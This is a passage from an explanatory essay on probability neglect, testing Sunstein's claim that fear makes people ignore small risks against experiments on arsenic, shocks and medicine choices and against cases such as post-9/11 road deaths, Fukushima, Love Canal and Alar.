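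The replication had about 180 times as many participants as the original, so the failure is unlikely to be bad luck. The original result was also fragile, since its 95% confidence interval (the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data) ran from barely above zero to 1.74. Many of the other findings in the project also shrank or disappeared, and Klein and colleagues found an effect in the original direction for only 15 of the 28.

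Their project did not include the shock experiment, so it is wrong to say that the shock result failed to replicate. FORRT, an organization that promotes open and reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replications. The atlas entry *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* lists only the Many Labs 2 attempt, which it records as a failure, and no attempt to repeat the shock experiment.

The failure still matters for Sunstein's thesis because both experiments were meant to support the same theory, and he applies his claim to hope as well as fear, for instance to explain why people buy lottery tickets. If strong feelings generally made people less sensitive to probability, the kiss should have kept more of its appeal than the $50 when both became unlikely. Perhaps fear affects people differently from pleasant anticipation, or a kiss from a film star doesn't excite most people much. In either case,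 supporters of the theory need new evidence about fear and can't count the original kiss experiment in its favor.

### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein's own experiment comes closer to isolating emotion, because it kept the harm the same and changed only the description. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of either one in a million or one in 100,000 from arsenic in their drinking water. Half the groups read only that the risk was of cancer. The others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Everyone picked a sum from a list that began with $0 and $25 and ended with "$800 or more".

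Zeckhauser and Sunstein later ran the same experiment with 67 students at Harvard Law School. The table gives mean payments, with medians in parentheses.

| | Plain, 1 in 1,000,000 | Plain, 1 in 100,000 | Vivid, 1 in 1,000,000 | Vivid, 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | $71 ($25) | $194 ($100) | $133 ($100) | $241 ($100) |
| Harvard | $59 ($25) | $241 ($100) | $212 ($200) | $250 ($100) |

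At Chicago, the tenfold rise in risk raised the mean payment by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the vivid one. This is the pattern Sunstein predicted, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance. He called the result inconclusive but "highly suggestive". In dollars, the two increases were similar, at $123 and $108. The percentages differ mainly because students who read the vivid description already offered more for the smaller risk.

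The general insensitivity to probability was much clearer. Across both descriptions, a tenfold increase in risk only about doubled the mean payment, from $104 to $221. That increase was statistically significant, so these students did respond to probability, and they responded more than the people in Kunreuther's studies. The vivid wording raised the overall mean from $130 to $188, but this increase was not statistically significant.

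The Harvard results are better evidence for the role of emotion. Mean payments were about four times as high for the larger risk when students read the plain description, but only 18% higher when they read the vivid one, and the median with the vivid description was lower for the larger risk. Zeckhauser and Sunstein report that this difference between the descriptions was highly significant. But only 28 students read the vivid version, 15 with the smaller risk and 13 with the larger.

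The median payment was $100 in all four groups that considered the larger risk. The vivid description raised only the median for the smaller risk. Sunstein's thesis predicts this if fear makes people treat a remote danger like a more likely one. But the students may also have had a rough limit, perhaps $100, on what they would spend on clean water, and the gruesome description may have pushed more of them up to that limit. Payments for the two risks would then converge even if the students still had the probability in mind. A study with several more levels of risk could help separate these explanations.

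### When "did not vary" is too strong

In the abstract of their published article, *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011), Sunstein and Zeckhauser left out the caution of 2002. They wrote that willingness to pay to eliminate the vividly described arsenic risk "did not vary" despite the tenfold difference in risk. The Harvard medians fit that description only in that they did not rise, and the mean payment at Chicago rose by 81%. In their 2010 book chapter, by contrast, they acknowledged that the Chicago sample was too small for firm conclusions.

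The abstract also says that people demanded the same payment for a 1% chance of a shock as for a certain one. This result comes from a new experiment with students from the same Harvard class, not from Rottenstreich and Hsee's. The students named the smallest payment for which they would accept a shock. If it was below a price that the experimenters had set, the deal would go ahead at the experimenters' price. Students had a reason to answer honestly, since asking for too much could lose them a deal they wanted, and asking for too little could get them a shock for less money than they thought it deserved. Some would face the shock straight after class and others a year later.

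| | Shock after class: mean (median) | Shock in a year: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain shock | $1,283 ($50) | $1,966 ($100) |
| 1% chance of a shock | $661 ($50) | $824 ($50) |

The mean price was about twice as high when the shock was certain, but a few students had demanded enormous sums, so the medians are a better guide. The median was $50 at both probabilities among students who would face the shock after class, and it doubled among the others. None of the differences came close to statistical significance, but each of the four groups had only 12 to 23 students, so the tests could easily have missed a real difference. Still, a hundredfold difference in risk should have produced a huge difference in price. It is reasonable to conclude that the students responded far too weakly to probability, though the experiment cannot show that they did not respond at all.

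The experiment also cannot show that fear was the reason, because no group faced a milder outcome. The year's delay came closest to testing the role of emotion. Zeckhauser and Sunstein expected a year of waiting to make students more anxious and so raise the price they demanded, but they found no significant effect. They suggest that the mere thought of a shock may have aroused enough emotion that waiting added nothing. That may be true, but testing it would require a calmer group for comparison.

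### Outrage

The risk communication specialist Peter Sandman and his colleagues compared how people reacted to radiation from nuclear waste, which they can blame on someone else, and from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. The researchers expected only the waste to cause outrage. People's reactions to radon differed significantly with the level of risk, but they responded to nuclear waste in the same way whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in a million.

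People saw nuclear waste as a much greater threat than radon when the risk was the same, and were much more inclined to act on it. Sandman's team reported that outrage had practically as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When the team compared the numbers with normal levels of risk to help people understand them, outrage still had nearly as large an effect as a 2,000-fold difference.

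The 4,000-fold comparison is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. The gap in perceived threat between waste and radon was about as large as the gap between a high risk and one 4,000 times smaller. So people did respond to probability when the difference was big enough, as Sunstein concedes they often do. They may also have thought it worse to be harmed by someone else's waste than by a natural gas, even if they knew how likely each harm was. Sunstein and Zeckhauser raise the related possibility in a footnote that people want compensation for the outrage itself, in an amount that depends little on the odds.

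The flat response to nuclear waste is harder to explain away, because only the probability changed, not the source of the danger. Together with the clear response to radon, it fits Sunstein's thesis well. But outrage is anger at whoever caused the danger, and a person can be angry about nuclear waste without being frightened of it. Zeckhauser and Sunstein treat outrage as a separate emotion that can lead people to neglect probability, much as fear can.

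### Fear, worry and decisions

The arsenic experiments varied the wording of a question, on the assumption that this changed how the students felt. When Slovic objected that people cannot experience fear over a sustained period, Zeckhauser and Sunstein replied that their questions still draw attention to a risk and can stir severe emotions as people answer. But a sentence about a gruesome cancer may not frighten a law student, and someone who has just heard about a nearby case of anthrax is probably much more afraid. The experiments might therefore underestimate the effect of real terror.

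Some of the studies Sunstein cites did measure emotion more directly. In one group of experiments, people waited through a countdown for a painful shock while researchers recorded their physical reactions. People reacted more strongly when the shock they were waiting for was stronger, but the probability of getting it made no difference. Fear, at least of this immediate kind, seems to depend much more on what might happen than on how likely it is.

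But people's decisions don't always follow their feelings. In another study, people said how worried they were about risky investments and the most they would pay for them. The chances of gain and loss had little effect on their worry but did affect the prices. Sunstein notes that most people would not feel strongly about these investments, so someone who is terrified may still ignore the odds when making a decision.

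Vivid outcomes can also mislead people about the odds. Eric Johnson and colleagues found that people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than against all causes, which include terrorism. Sunstein thinks the word "terrorism" makes people picture a disaster and neglect its probability. But the word might make an attack seem more likely, in which case these people would be making Ruth's mistake rather than Owen's.

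The evidence that emotion in particular makes people neglect probability is suggestive but thin. The significant contrast in the Harvard arsenic study, the flat response to nuclear waste and the shock experiment all support the idea, although the difficulty of putting a price on a shock may explain part of the last result. But the kiss experiment failed in a sample of more than 7,000 people. Fear itself may respond very little to the odds, and if so, people who feel as Owen does could be common. It is much less certain that fear is why they would pay the same at any odds, because Kunreuther's participants priced insurance that way without anyone trying to frighten them.

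## Why do small probabilities lose their effect on judgment?

Fear at most partly explains why small probabilities have so little effect on people's judgments. Psychologists have proposed several other explanations. People may misjudge how likely the harm is, or they may know the odds but be unable to use them.

### Vivid examples and bad feelings

Availability makes vivid events seem more common than they are. If it explains why people fear plane crashes, their estimates of the odds should rise along with their fear, and a credible figure should lower both. But availability does not easily explain experiments like the arsenic study, in which the question gave the odds. It could do so only if the students read "one in a million" and assumed something worse. An experimenter could check this by asking people afterwards what odds they had in mind.

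People may also judge a risk by how they feel about its source. Melissa Finucane and colleagues called this shortcut the affect heuristic in 2000. A person who is asked how risky nuclear power is may in effect answer the easier question of whether they like it. If so, bad news about its risks should also make it seem less useful, and good news about its benefits should make it seem safer. A probability like one in a million would affect their judgment only if it changed their overall feeling.

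In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated Finucane's main experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on a ten-point scale. They then read a short text describing either the risks or the benefits as high or low, and rated both again. The table shows how much their ratings changed for whichever of the two the text did not describe.

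| The text described | Predicted effect | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit seems lower | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit seems higher | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk seems lower | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk seems higher | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held, but reading that a technology has few benefits did not make it seem riskier, perhaps because such news arouses little feeling. Participants may also have known that technologies with few benefits are rarely very dangerous, since people have little reason to accept serious danger for little benefit.

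Efendic and colleagues say that neither their study nor the original shows that feelings cause these changes. Some people may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. Even so, people thought a technology was safer after reading about its uses, which are not evidence about how often it kills.

In 2001 George Loewenstein and colleagues proposed a different role for emotion, which they called "risk as feelings". They argued that fear depends on how vivid and close a danger seems, and may have little to do with what a person believes about the odds. That would explain why physical reactions in the countdown experiments did not depend on the chance of a shock, and why people like Owen stay afraid even when they know the odds.

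### Numbers with nothing to compare them to

Christopher Hsee, who also worked on the shock experiment, has an explanation that doesn't require fear. He asked people what they would pay for used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered far more for the larger one, but when each person saw only one, the smaller dictionary got the higher offers. A torn cover is easy to judge without a comparison, whereas few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary.

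Hsee uses "evaluability" to mean how easily people can tell whether a value is good or bad. A risk of one in 100,000 is hard to judge on its own, like the number of entries in a dictionary, whereas a gruesome cancer is easy to recognize as bad, like a torn cover. If small probabilities lose their effect because they are hard to evaluate, people should respond weakly to them even when the outcome arouses little emotion, as Kunreuther's participants did. They should respond more strongly when they can compare several risks.

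People can use probabilities well when the numbers are familiar. In *The Affect Heuristic and the Attractiveness of Simple Gambles*, Bateman, Dent and colleagues (2007) had 297 students each rate one gamble on a scale from 0 to 20. When the chance of winning rose fourfold, from 7 in 36 to 28 in 36, the average rating rose from 6.4 to 14.0. When the prize rose fourfold, from $3 to $12, the average rose only from 9.4 to 10.8. The students could tell that 7 in 36 is a poor chance, but not whether $9 is a good prize. Chances of one in 100,000 and one in a million are harder to judge than 7 in 36, because both are practically zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

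Bateman and colleagues also mention earlier research in which people gave more weight to the prize than to the odds when they priced a gamble instead of rating it. In most of the experiments Sunstein relies on, people had to name a price. Some of the neglect in those studies may therefore come from asking for a price, and people might respond more to the odds if they rated the risks or chose between them.

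### Probability weighting

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. It replaces each probability with a decision weight, which is how much that probability counts in the choice. A common formula for the weight of a probability p is:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The parameter γ (gamma) sets how strongly the weight responds to changes in probability, and δ (delta) raises or lowers the whole curve. When both equal 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is below 1, the curve is steep near 0 and near 1 but flatter in between, so small probabilities count for more than they should and differences between moderate ones count for less. When the probability is very small, a tenfold rise in it multiplies the weight by roughly 10^γ.

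Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, estimated γ and δ for people choosing between possible losses of money and between medicines with possible side effects. The averages were γ = 0.49 and δ = 1.72 for money, and γ = 0.34 and δ = 5.58 for side effects. The table gives the weights these values imply. Its last column sets γ to zero, which gives every probability between 0 and 1 the same weight (50% if δ is 1).

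| Probability | No distortion | Money | Side effects | Complete neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.20% | 4.8% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.61% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 15% | 54% | 50% |

Raising a probability from one in a million to one in 100,000 should multiply its weight by 10, but multiplies it by only 3.1 for money and 2.1 for side effects. Among Sunstein's Chicago students, the average payment about doubled when the arsenic risk rose tenfold. If their payments were proportional to the weights, they behaved as if γ were about 0.33.

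Neglect is much easier to test over a wide range of probabilities than between two neighboring risks, where a doubling is hard to distinguish from no change in a small sample. As the risk increases from one in a million to one in 100, the weight for side effects rises elevenfold, whereas under complete neglect it would not rise at all.

The weights in the first two rows are extrapolations, since the lowest probability in the study was about 0.3%. People probably do not treat a one-in-a-million side effect as if its chance were one in 20. The formula also gives every possible outcome some weight, so it cannot describe the people in McClelland's insurance study who treated small risks as zero.

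### Choosing between medicines and between sums of money

In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) tested whether people weigh the odds unevenly or ignore them. They first asked 40 students in Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of twelve side effects, from fatigue to memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs, each with some chance of one side effect. They also made the same choices with each side effect replaced by a loss of the amount they had named.

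Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid a fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. Drug A has a 15% chance of causing fever, and Drug B has a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected loss is 3 francs for A and 2.50 for B, so a student who multiplies each loss by its probability picks B. A student who ignores the probabilities and avoids the worse outcome picks A, following what is called the minimax or maximin rule.

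The students reversed their preference 46% of the time between choosing among drugs and choosing among losses. The two sets of choices should have matched if the students had valued the side effects as they said. The researchers then worked out which rule best fitted each student's choices. They repeated the experiment with 96 other students, who had to click on boxes on a screen to see the outcomes and probabilities.

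Suter and colleagues tested probability neglect more strictly. Pachur's team had compared the minimax rule with the strict use of expected values, so students who used the odds but weighed them unevenly could have looked as if they ignored them. Suter's team compared minimax with prospect theory instead, and gave 82 students 44 choices of each kind, up from 13. Half the students also saw, next to each side effect, the price they had put on it. The table shows the percentage of students whose choices fitted each rule best. The remaining students' choices fitted neither.

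| | Money: used the odds | Money: ignored them | Drugs: used the odds | Drugs: ignored them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachur, first study | 60% | 5% | 30% | 45% |
| Pachur, hidden boxes | 73% | 21% | 20% | 76% |
| Suter, no prices shown | 95% | 0% | 29% | 31% |
| Suter, prices shown | 92.5% | 2.5% | 32.5% | 22.5% |

About 27% of students across Suter's two groups chose between drugs as if the odds did not exist, so complete neglect seems real but describes only a minority. At least 40% in each group fitted neither rule. Suter's team also tried a model that combines a feeling that ignores the odds with a calculation that uses them. The feeling had more than twice as much weight for drugs as for money, but the combined model did not explain the choices better than the two separate rules.

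The clicks on hidden boxes suggest that most students whose choices fitted the minimax rule saw the probabilities but gave them little or no weight. Each problem had four probability boxes, and these students clicked on them 4.4 times on average, compared with 5.2 for those who followed expected value. In choices about money, students as a whole clicked on outcomes and probabilities equally often, about 5.5 times each per problem. In choices between drugs, they clicked on outcomes 4.5 times and on probabilities 4.0 times, which is still about once per probability box.

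A weighting curve may be flat partly because people pay little attention to probabilities. Pachur, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues (2018), in *Prospect Theory Reflects Selective Allocation of Attention*, found that people who looked less at probabilities before choosing also had more strongly curved weighting functions. Prospect theory describes only what people choose, so someone who often skips the odds could have the same curve as someone who reads them but underuses them.

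### Is it the feeling or the lack of a price?

Side effects arouse different feelings than sums of money do, but they also lack a price. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, argued that the lack of a price explains results like those of the shock experiment. They found that people are generally less sensitive to probability when the outcome is not money. In one of their experiments, people first put a price on an item and then valued a chance of winning it. These valuations responded to the odds as much as valuations of a cash lottery did.

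That experiment used ordinary consumer goods, which arouse little emotion. Suter's students also had prices for the side effects, and half of them saw those prices as they chose, but seeing them made no clear difference to their choices. Putting a price on an outcome may therefore be enough to make people consider its probability when the outcome is a coffee mug, but not when it is as unpleasant as a week of memory loss.

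Suter's team also looked for an effect of emotion within each kind of outcome. When students chose between monetary losses, γ was 0.42 for less upsetting losses and 0.23 for more upsetting ones. For side effects the drop was smaller, from 0.29 to 0.22. But the median monetary loss was 15 francs in the less upsetting group and 200 francs in the other, so people may treat the odds differently when more is at stake, regardless of how they feel about it.

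The prices are another weakness. The middle 90% of Suter's students said they would pay between 5 and 1,500 francs to avoid a week of fever. In Pachur's first study, students rated how upsetting different outcomes would be on a ten-point scale. They gave memory loss 9.5 and paying the price they had named to avoid it 7.5. A student who thinks memory loss is much worse than paying that price may be right to choose a more likely fever over a less likely memory loss, but the researchers would wrongly conclude that he had ignored the odds. However, Pachur's team got very similar results when they used the students' ratings instead of the prices, so bad prices are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

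Strong feelings might also leave people with too little mental capacity to combine outcomes with odds. If so, rushing people should make them rely even more on outcomes when choosing between drugs. Philips, Pachur and colleagues tested this in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* by telling some of their 153 students to choose as fast as possible and others to take their time. The gap between choices about drugs and choices about money did not grow under time pressure, and by some measures it shrank slightly. A lack of mental capacity is therefore probably not the main cause.

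### What makes the odds matter again

These explanations call for different remedies. If people give small probabilities too much weight, as Rottenstreich and Hsee argued, drawing less attention to them might help. Pachur and colleagues point out that if people instead ignore probabilities, the right response is to draw more attention to them.

Comparing options side by side can change judgments a lot. When Bateman's team offered American students a 7-in-36 chance of $9, the average rating was 9.4 out of 20. Other students rated the same gamble with a 5-cent loss if they did not win, and their average was 14.9, even though that version is plainly worse. The researchers think the tiny loss made $9 look good by comparison. When 44 British students rated both versions in pounds and pence, they gave the gamble with no loss a higher average rating, 13.1 against 9.8. Comparison corrected a mistake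 about the payoff here, but it seems to help less with tiny probabilities, since many people in Jones-Lee's study compared them and still offered the same amount each time.

A risk ladder shows where a risk falls on a scale that also includes familiar risks. Sandman similarly compared radiation risks with normal levels. This clear explanation reduced the effect of outrage only slightly, from the equivalent of a 4,000-fold difference in risk to that of a 2,000-fold difference, or from 3.6 tenfold steps to 3.3.

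Another approach is to draw the probability. Pachur's team suggest icon arrays, which are grids of small figures with the people harmed shown in color, but neither they nor Suter's team tested them. Three colored figures among a thousand are easy to take in, but an array for a one-in-a-million risk would fill a square meter even if each figure took up only a square millimeter. For risks this small, it may be easier to state the risk over a longer period, as Slovic's team did for seat belts, because people have some feeling for a lifetime risk of one in a hundred.

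Numeracy, or skill with numbers, should help if the difficulty is mainly arithmetic. But the law students at Chicago and Harvard, who were probably better at arithmetic than most people, still responded too weakly to a tenfold difference in the arsenic risk. They may have been able to calculate the right answer but had no reason to think the question called for a calculation.

If someone changes his answer as soon as he sees a second risk beside the first, his original answer probably didn't reflect a settled value. Much of the weak response to tiny probabilities seems to come from this difficulty in judging a risk on its own, especially in surveys where each person sees a single unfamiliar number. The explanation is less clear for outcomes that people dread. Some of Suter's students kept choosing the milder side effect at almost any odds, even with their own prices for the side effects in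 front of them. They may have been avoiding a hard calculation, or they may have cared more about ruling out memory loss than about getting the best average result. To find out, a researcher could show these students their choices about money and medicines, explain where the two conflict, and ask which they would like to change.

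## What happens when people and governments act on dread?

In most of the experiments on probability, people only imagined a danger. After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, killing about 3,000 people, Americans faced a real decision about whether to keep flying. Those who drove instead avoided the risk of hijacking but took on the risk of a road accident, which is called risk substitution. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that this substitution killed more people than had died as passengers on the four planes.

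### Counting the extra road deaths

In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, Gigerenzer (2004) estimated that there were 353 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001. He extended the count to a full year in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006). He uses "dread risk" to mean an unlikely event that kills many people at once, not the factor Slovic found in people's ratings. He had to show that Americans flew less, that some of them drove instead, and that more people died on the roads as a result.

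Airline passenger miles were 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, and still 12% lower in December. Nobody records how many people drive because they are afraid to fly, so Gigerenzer used total miles driven. He expected the largest increase on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic. The table shows how much driving grew compared with the same months a year earlier.

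| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | 0.5% | −0.2% |

To estimate the extra road deaths, Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes for each calendar month from 1996 to 2000, when the figures were very stable. He added nine a month because the first part of 2001 had been slightly worse. Fatal crashes exceeded this baseline in every month from October 2001 to September 2002, by 1,505 in all. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that makes 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 deaths on the planes. Gigerenzer stresses that this is an estimate, because without an experiment he cannot rule out every other explanation.

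Driving and fatal crashes rose together after the attacks and returned to normal together a year later, which is good evidence that the attacks had something to do with both. But the two increases differed in timing and size. The extra driving on rural interstates was greatest in late 2001, when there were about 106 extra fatal crashes a month. Over the next nine months the extra driving shrank, yet the extra crashes rose to 132 a month. Driving grew about two percentage points faster than before the attacks, while fatal crashes were roughly 4% above the baseline. Unless the extra miles were unusually dangerous, they would explain only about half of the extra fatal crashes.

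### Fear at the wheel

Su, Tran and colleagues offered another explanation in *Driving under the influence (of stress)* (2009), suggesting that stress made people near the attacks drive worse. They found no statistically significant national increase in either miles driven or road deaths in the last three months of 2001. In the Northeast, where most of the victims of the attacks had died, road deaths did rise significantly, and so did fatal accidents involving a citation for alcohol or drugs.

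Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) explain in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* why the two sides read the same traffic figures differently. Between 1970 and 2004, driving in a given month was on average 2.91% higher than in the same month a year earlier. Growth of 2.9% in late 2001 was therefore ordinary, and the slow growth earlier that year was unusual.

Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier replied in 2012, using figures for each state. Ayton and colleagues report that monthly driving in late 2001 was 27.2 miles per person higher than a year before, compared with an average increase of 9.9 miles in the previous five years. Driving rose most in states with many highway miles or many cars per person, and being close to New York mattered less. Deaths rose where driving had risen, and had no clear relation to distance from New York. Stress alone does not easily explain this, though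 some people may have driven more while others drove worse.

The difference matters because a driver distracted by grief has not chosen a more dangerous way to travel, so telling her that planes are safer than cars would not help her.

Economists have produced larger estimates. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, controlled for weather, road conditions and trends over time, and attributed 327 road deaths a month in late 2001 to travelers' response to the attacks. That is nearly as many each month as Gigerenzer first found in three. They put the total at up to 2,300. So researchers have looked at the same few months and found anything from no significant national increase to about a thousand deaths. Some increase is likely, because the figures for all the states and the economists' controls both point to one, but its size is very uncertain.­

 

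These figures are all totals, so they can't show whether any particular person died on the road because she was afraid to fly. The title of one critique of Gigerenzer's first article is a question about whether he had committed the "ecological fallacy", which means drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole group. Ayton and colleagues mention a finding that partly answers this worry. Fatal accidents rose more among drivers from out of state, who were more likely to be on trips people usually make by plane.

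### Was it a mistake to drive?

Gigerenzer cites a calculation that driving 12 miles carries about the same chance of death as a nonstop flight. By that figure, someone who drove 300 miles instead of flying ran about 25 times the risk. The drive would have been safer only if flying had become more than 25 times as dangerous.

In October 2001 nobody could be sure that flying hadn't become more dangerous. Ayton and colleagues point out that the attacks might have been the first of many, and that someone tried to blow up an American airliner only 14 weeks later. A traveler who drove because she expected a hijacking every week was making an estimate, like Ruth, and a mistaken one, though the mistake is much easier to see now. In the traffic figures she would look the same as a traveler who, like Owen, would have driven whatever the odds.

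### Madrid and London

On 11 March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. López-Rousseau found, in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (2005), that Spaniards also avoided the form of transport that terrorists had attacked, but no extra road deaths followed. Train travel fell for about two months. Road traffic and fatal highway accidents also fell.

Gigerenzer suggests that Spaniards depended less on cars, had better public transport, and had lived with terrorism for decades. The last explanation looks weaker because Londoners had also lived with decades of bombings, yet their travel changed after July 2005, when bombs on three underground trains and a bus killed 52 people. Ayton and colleagues used figures from earlier years to predict how many people would have traveled without the attacks. In the nine months after the attacks, Londoners made 7.1%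 fewer underground journeys than predicted, and counts of cyclists on main roads were 10.6% higher than predicted.

Cycling in London was about 16 times as deadly per trip as the underground. In the second half of 2005, 214 more cyclists were killed or injured than the researchers had predicted, an increase of 15.4%. Casualties in cars did not rise. Driving into central London was expensive and parking was scarce, so frightened commuters had more reason to buy a bicycle than to drive.

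However, fewer than one in 200 cycling casualties in London died in a typical year, so the 214 extra casualties probably included only about one death. The same fear seems to have had very different consequences in the three countries, depending on what other transport people could use.

### When governments respond

After the September 11 attacks, some Americans may have stopped flying because new security checks made short flights slower and more expensive. Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes an essay that cites an estimate of 500 or more extra road deaths a year from this cause. If the estimate is right, these travelers died because of the government's response to the attacks, whether or not they were afraid of flying.

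Security can also cost far more than other ways of saving lives. Ayton and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis by Stewart and Mueller, who estimated that the increase in American homeland security spending cost $64 million to $600 million a year for each life saved. Regulators usually consider $1 million to $10 million per life reasonable.

Japan's response to the Fukushima accident may have done similar hidden harm. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan's other nuclear plants later stopped, and power companies burned more fossil fuel, which raised the price of electricity. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how many people died because of the higher prices. The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should guard against a serious danger before science has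 proved it.

Neidell and colleagues estimated that higher prices led people to use less energy, and that with less heating, more of them died in very cold weather. They treat the price rise as exogenous, meaning that it came from outside the households they studied, which makes it a little like an experiment. If prices had risen because a hard winter made people use more heating, the cold itself could have explained the deaths. They concluded that higher prices killed more people than the accident had. They published the study in a journal as *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021).

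The comparison with the accident can't settle whether closing the plants was a mistake, because the people who died as a result of the accident would have died whether or not the other reactors kept running. The deaths caused by the closures should instead be compared with the deaths the closures could have prevented. Suppose that higher prices killed 1,000 people over several years, and that another accident would have killed 20,000. The closures would then have reduced expected deaths if the chance of another accident in those years was above 5%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who defends or criticizes the closures in terms of expected deaths needs an estimate of that chance. The Japanese had good reason to distrust the old estimates after a meltdown that few had expected.

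An estimate of deaths from higher prices also leaves out deaths from air pollution caused by burning more fossil fuel, which count against the closures, and the homes and farmland that another accident might have made unusable, which count in favor of the closures. The government could in principle have kept the reactors shut while helping poor households pay for heating, so some of the deaths may have resulted from how Japan carried out the decision.

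### When extra deaths show a mistake

A traveler who drives because she wants to stay alive has made a mistake by her own standard if driving is more likely to kill her. The extra road deaths are strong evidence against her choice if she cared only about survival.

A government may care about more than the number of deaths. Mira might count losing a region to radiation as a further loss, as she did with losing a country. She could accept every figure in the Fukushima study and still want the reactors closed. She might decide that closing them was not worth the winter deaths, but those deaths cannot prove that she was wrong to count the loss of a region separately. If officials closed the reactors without considering what harm that would cause, they may have chosen badly even by Mira's standards.

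### How fears spread

People can come to fear a danger that few of them have seen, mainly because other people are talking about it. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, call this an availability cascade. It begins when some people say that something is dangerous. Others who know little about it reasonably assume that the first group knows more, and repeat the claim. Some people have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. As the claim spreads, examples come to mind more easily, and the danger seems more likely.

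Their main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company had buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there before selling the site to the school board for $1. The old canal overflowed after heavy rain in 1976, and tests later found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, read about the waste in a newspaper in 1978 and went door to door to organize her neighbors. That August the state declared a health emergency and agreed to move 239 families.

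By then it was hard to express doubts in public. Residents called the governor, who was running for re-election, a murderer. In 1980 someone leaked a study that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and newspapers reported it before other scientists had reviewed it. Reviewers later judged the study unsound, but President Carter had already ordered another 700 families to be relocated. The same year, Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up old waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion.

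Kuran and Sunstein say it remains unproven that Love Canal ever posed a significant risk to anyone. In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took about 6,000 samples and found no evidence of contamination, and another federal department found the area as habitable as the areas used for comparison. Kuran and Sunstein also say that follow-up studies of residents found no abnormal health trends, but they rely for this on a report by the American Council on Science and Health, which critics, including the writer of an article in HuffPost, call a front for industry.

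A study of a few hundred families is also too small to detect a modest increase in a rare disease, and moving the families away would have prevented some of the harm that later studies looked for. Gibbs drew the opposite lesson, writing that "government will protect you from such poisoning only when you force it to". She could be right about other places even if Love Canal was safe.

### How dangerous was Alar?

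In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, warned about Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer. The television program *60 Minutes* reported the warning in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Schools stopped serving apples, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. Uniroyal, the manufacturer, stopped selling Alar in the United States later that year.

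The council estimated that one in every 4,200 preschool children exposed to Alar would develop cancer, which implied about 4,700 to 6,200 cases. The EPA first put the risk at one in 111,000. Its later estimate of one in 250,000 would mean roughly 80 to 100 cases among the same children. A United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people.

Defenders of the campaign deny that it was a false alarm. Negin says in *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real* that reporters are wrong to cite Alar as a case of environmentalists crying wolf. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows blames industry-funded public relations groups for spreading that story. Kuran and Sunstein themselves mention two writers who thought the campaign had "solid science" behind it.

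Someone who accepts the EPA's lower estimate can still defend removing Alar. In the *Los Angeles Times* (1994), the journalist Gregg Easterbrook argued that Alar did nothing truly important, so society was better off even if removing it made children only very slightly safer. By then apple sales had reached record levels. Easterbrook still criticized the news coverage, and few journalists had explained why the estimates differed so much. Kuran and Sunstein reply that more expensive apples might harm children's health by leading them to eat less fruit, but they don't estimate how many children this would affect.

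If the EPA was right, the parents who poured away apple juice were mostly making Ruth's mistake, because they had heard a figure about sixty times too high. Very few of them could have checked it. Kuran and Sunstein accept that people with little information can reasonably follow other people's judgment, and that these campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. They count the struggle for black civil rights among their examples of availability cascades. The fact that a belief spread this way is therefore not evidence that it is false.

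### Too little fear before a pandemic

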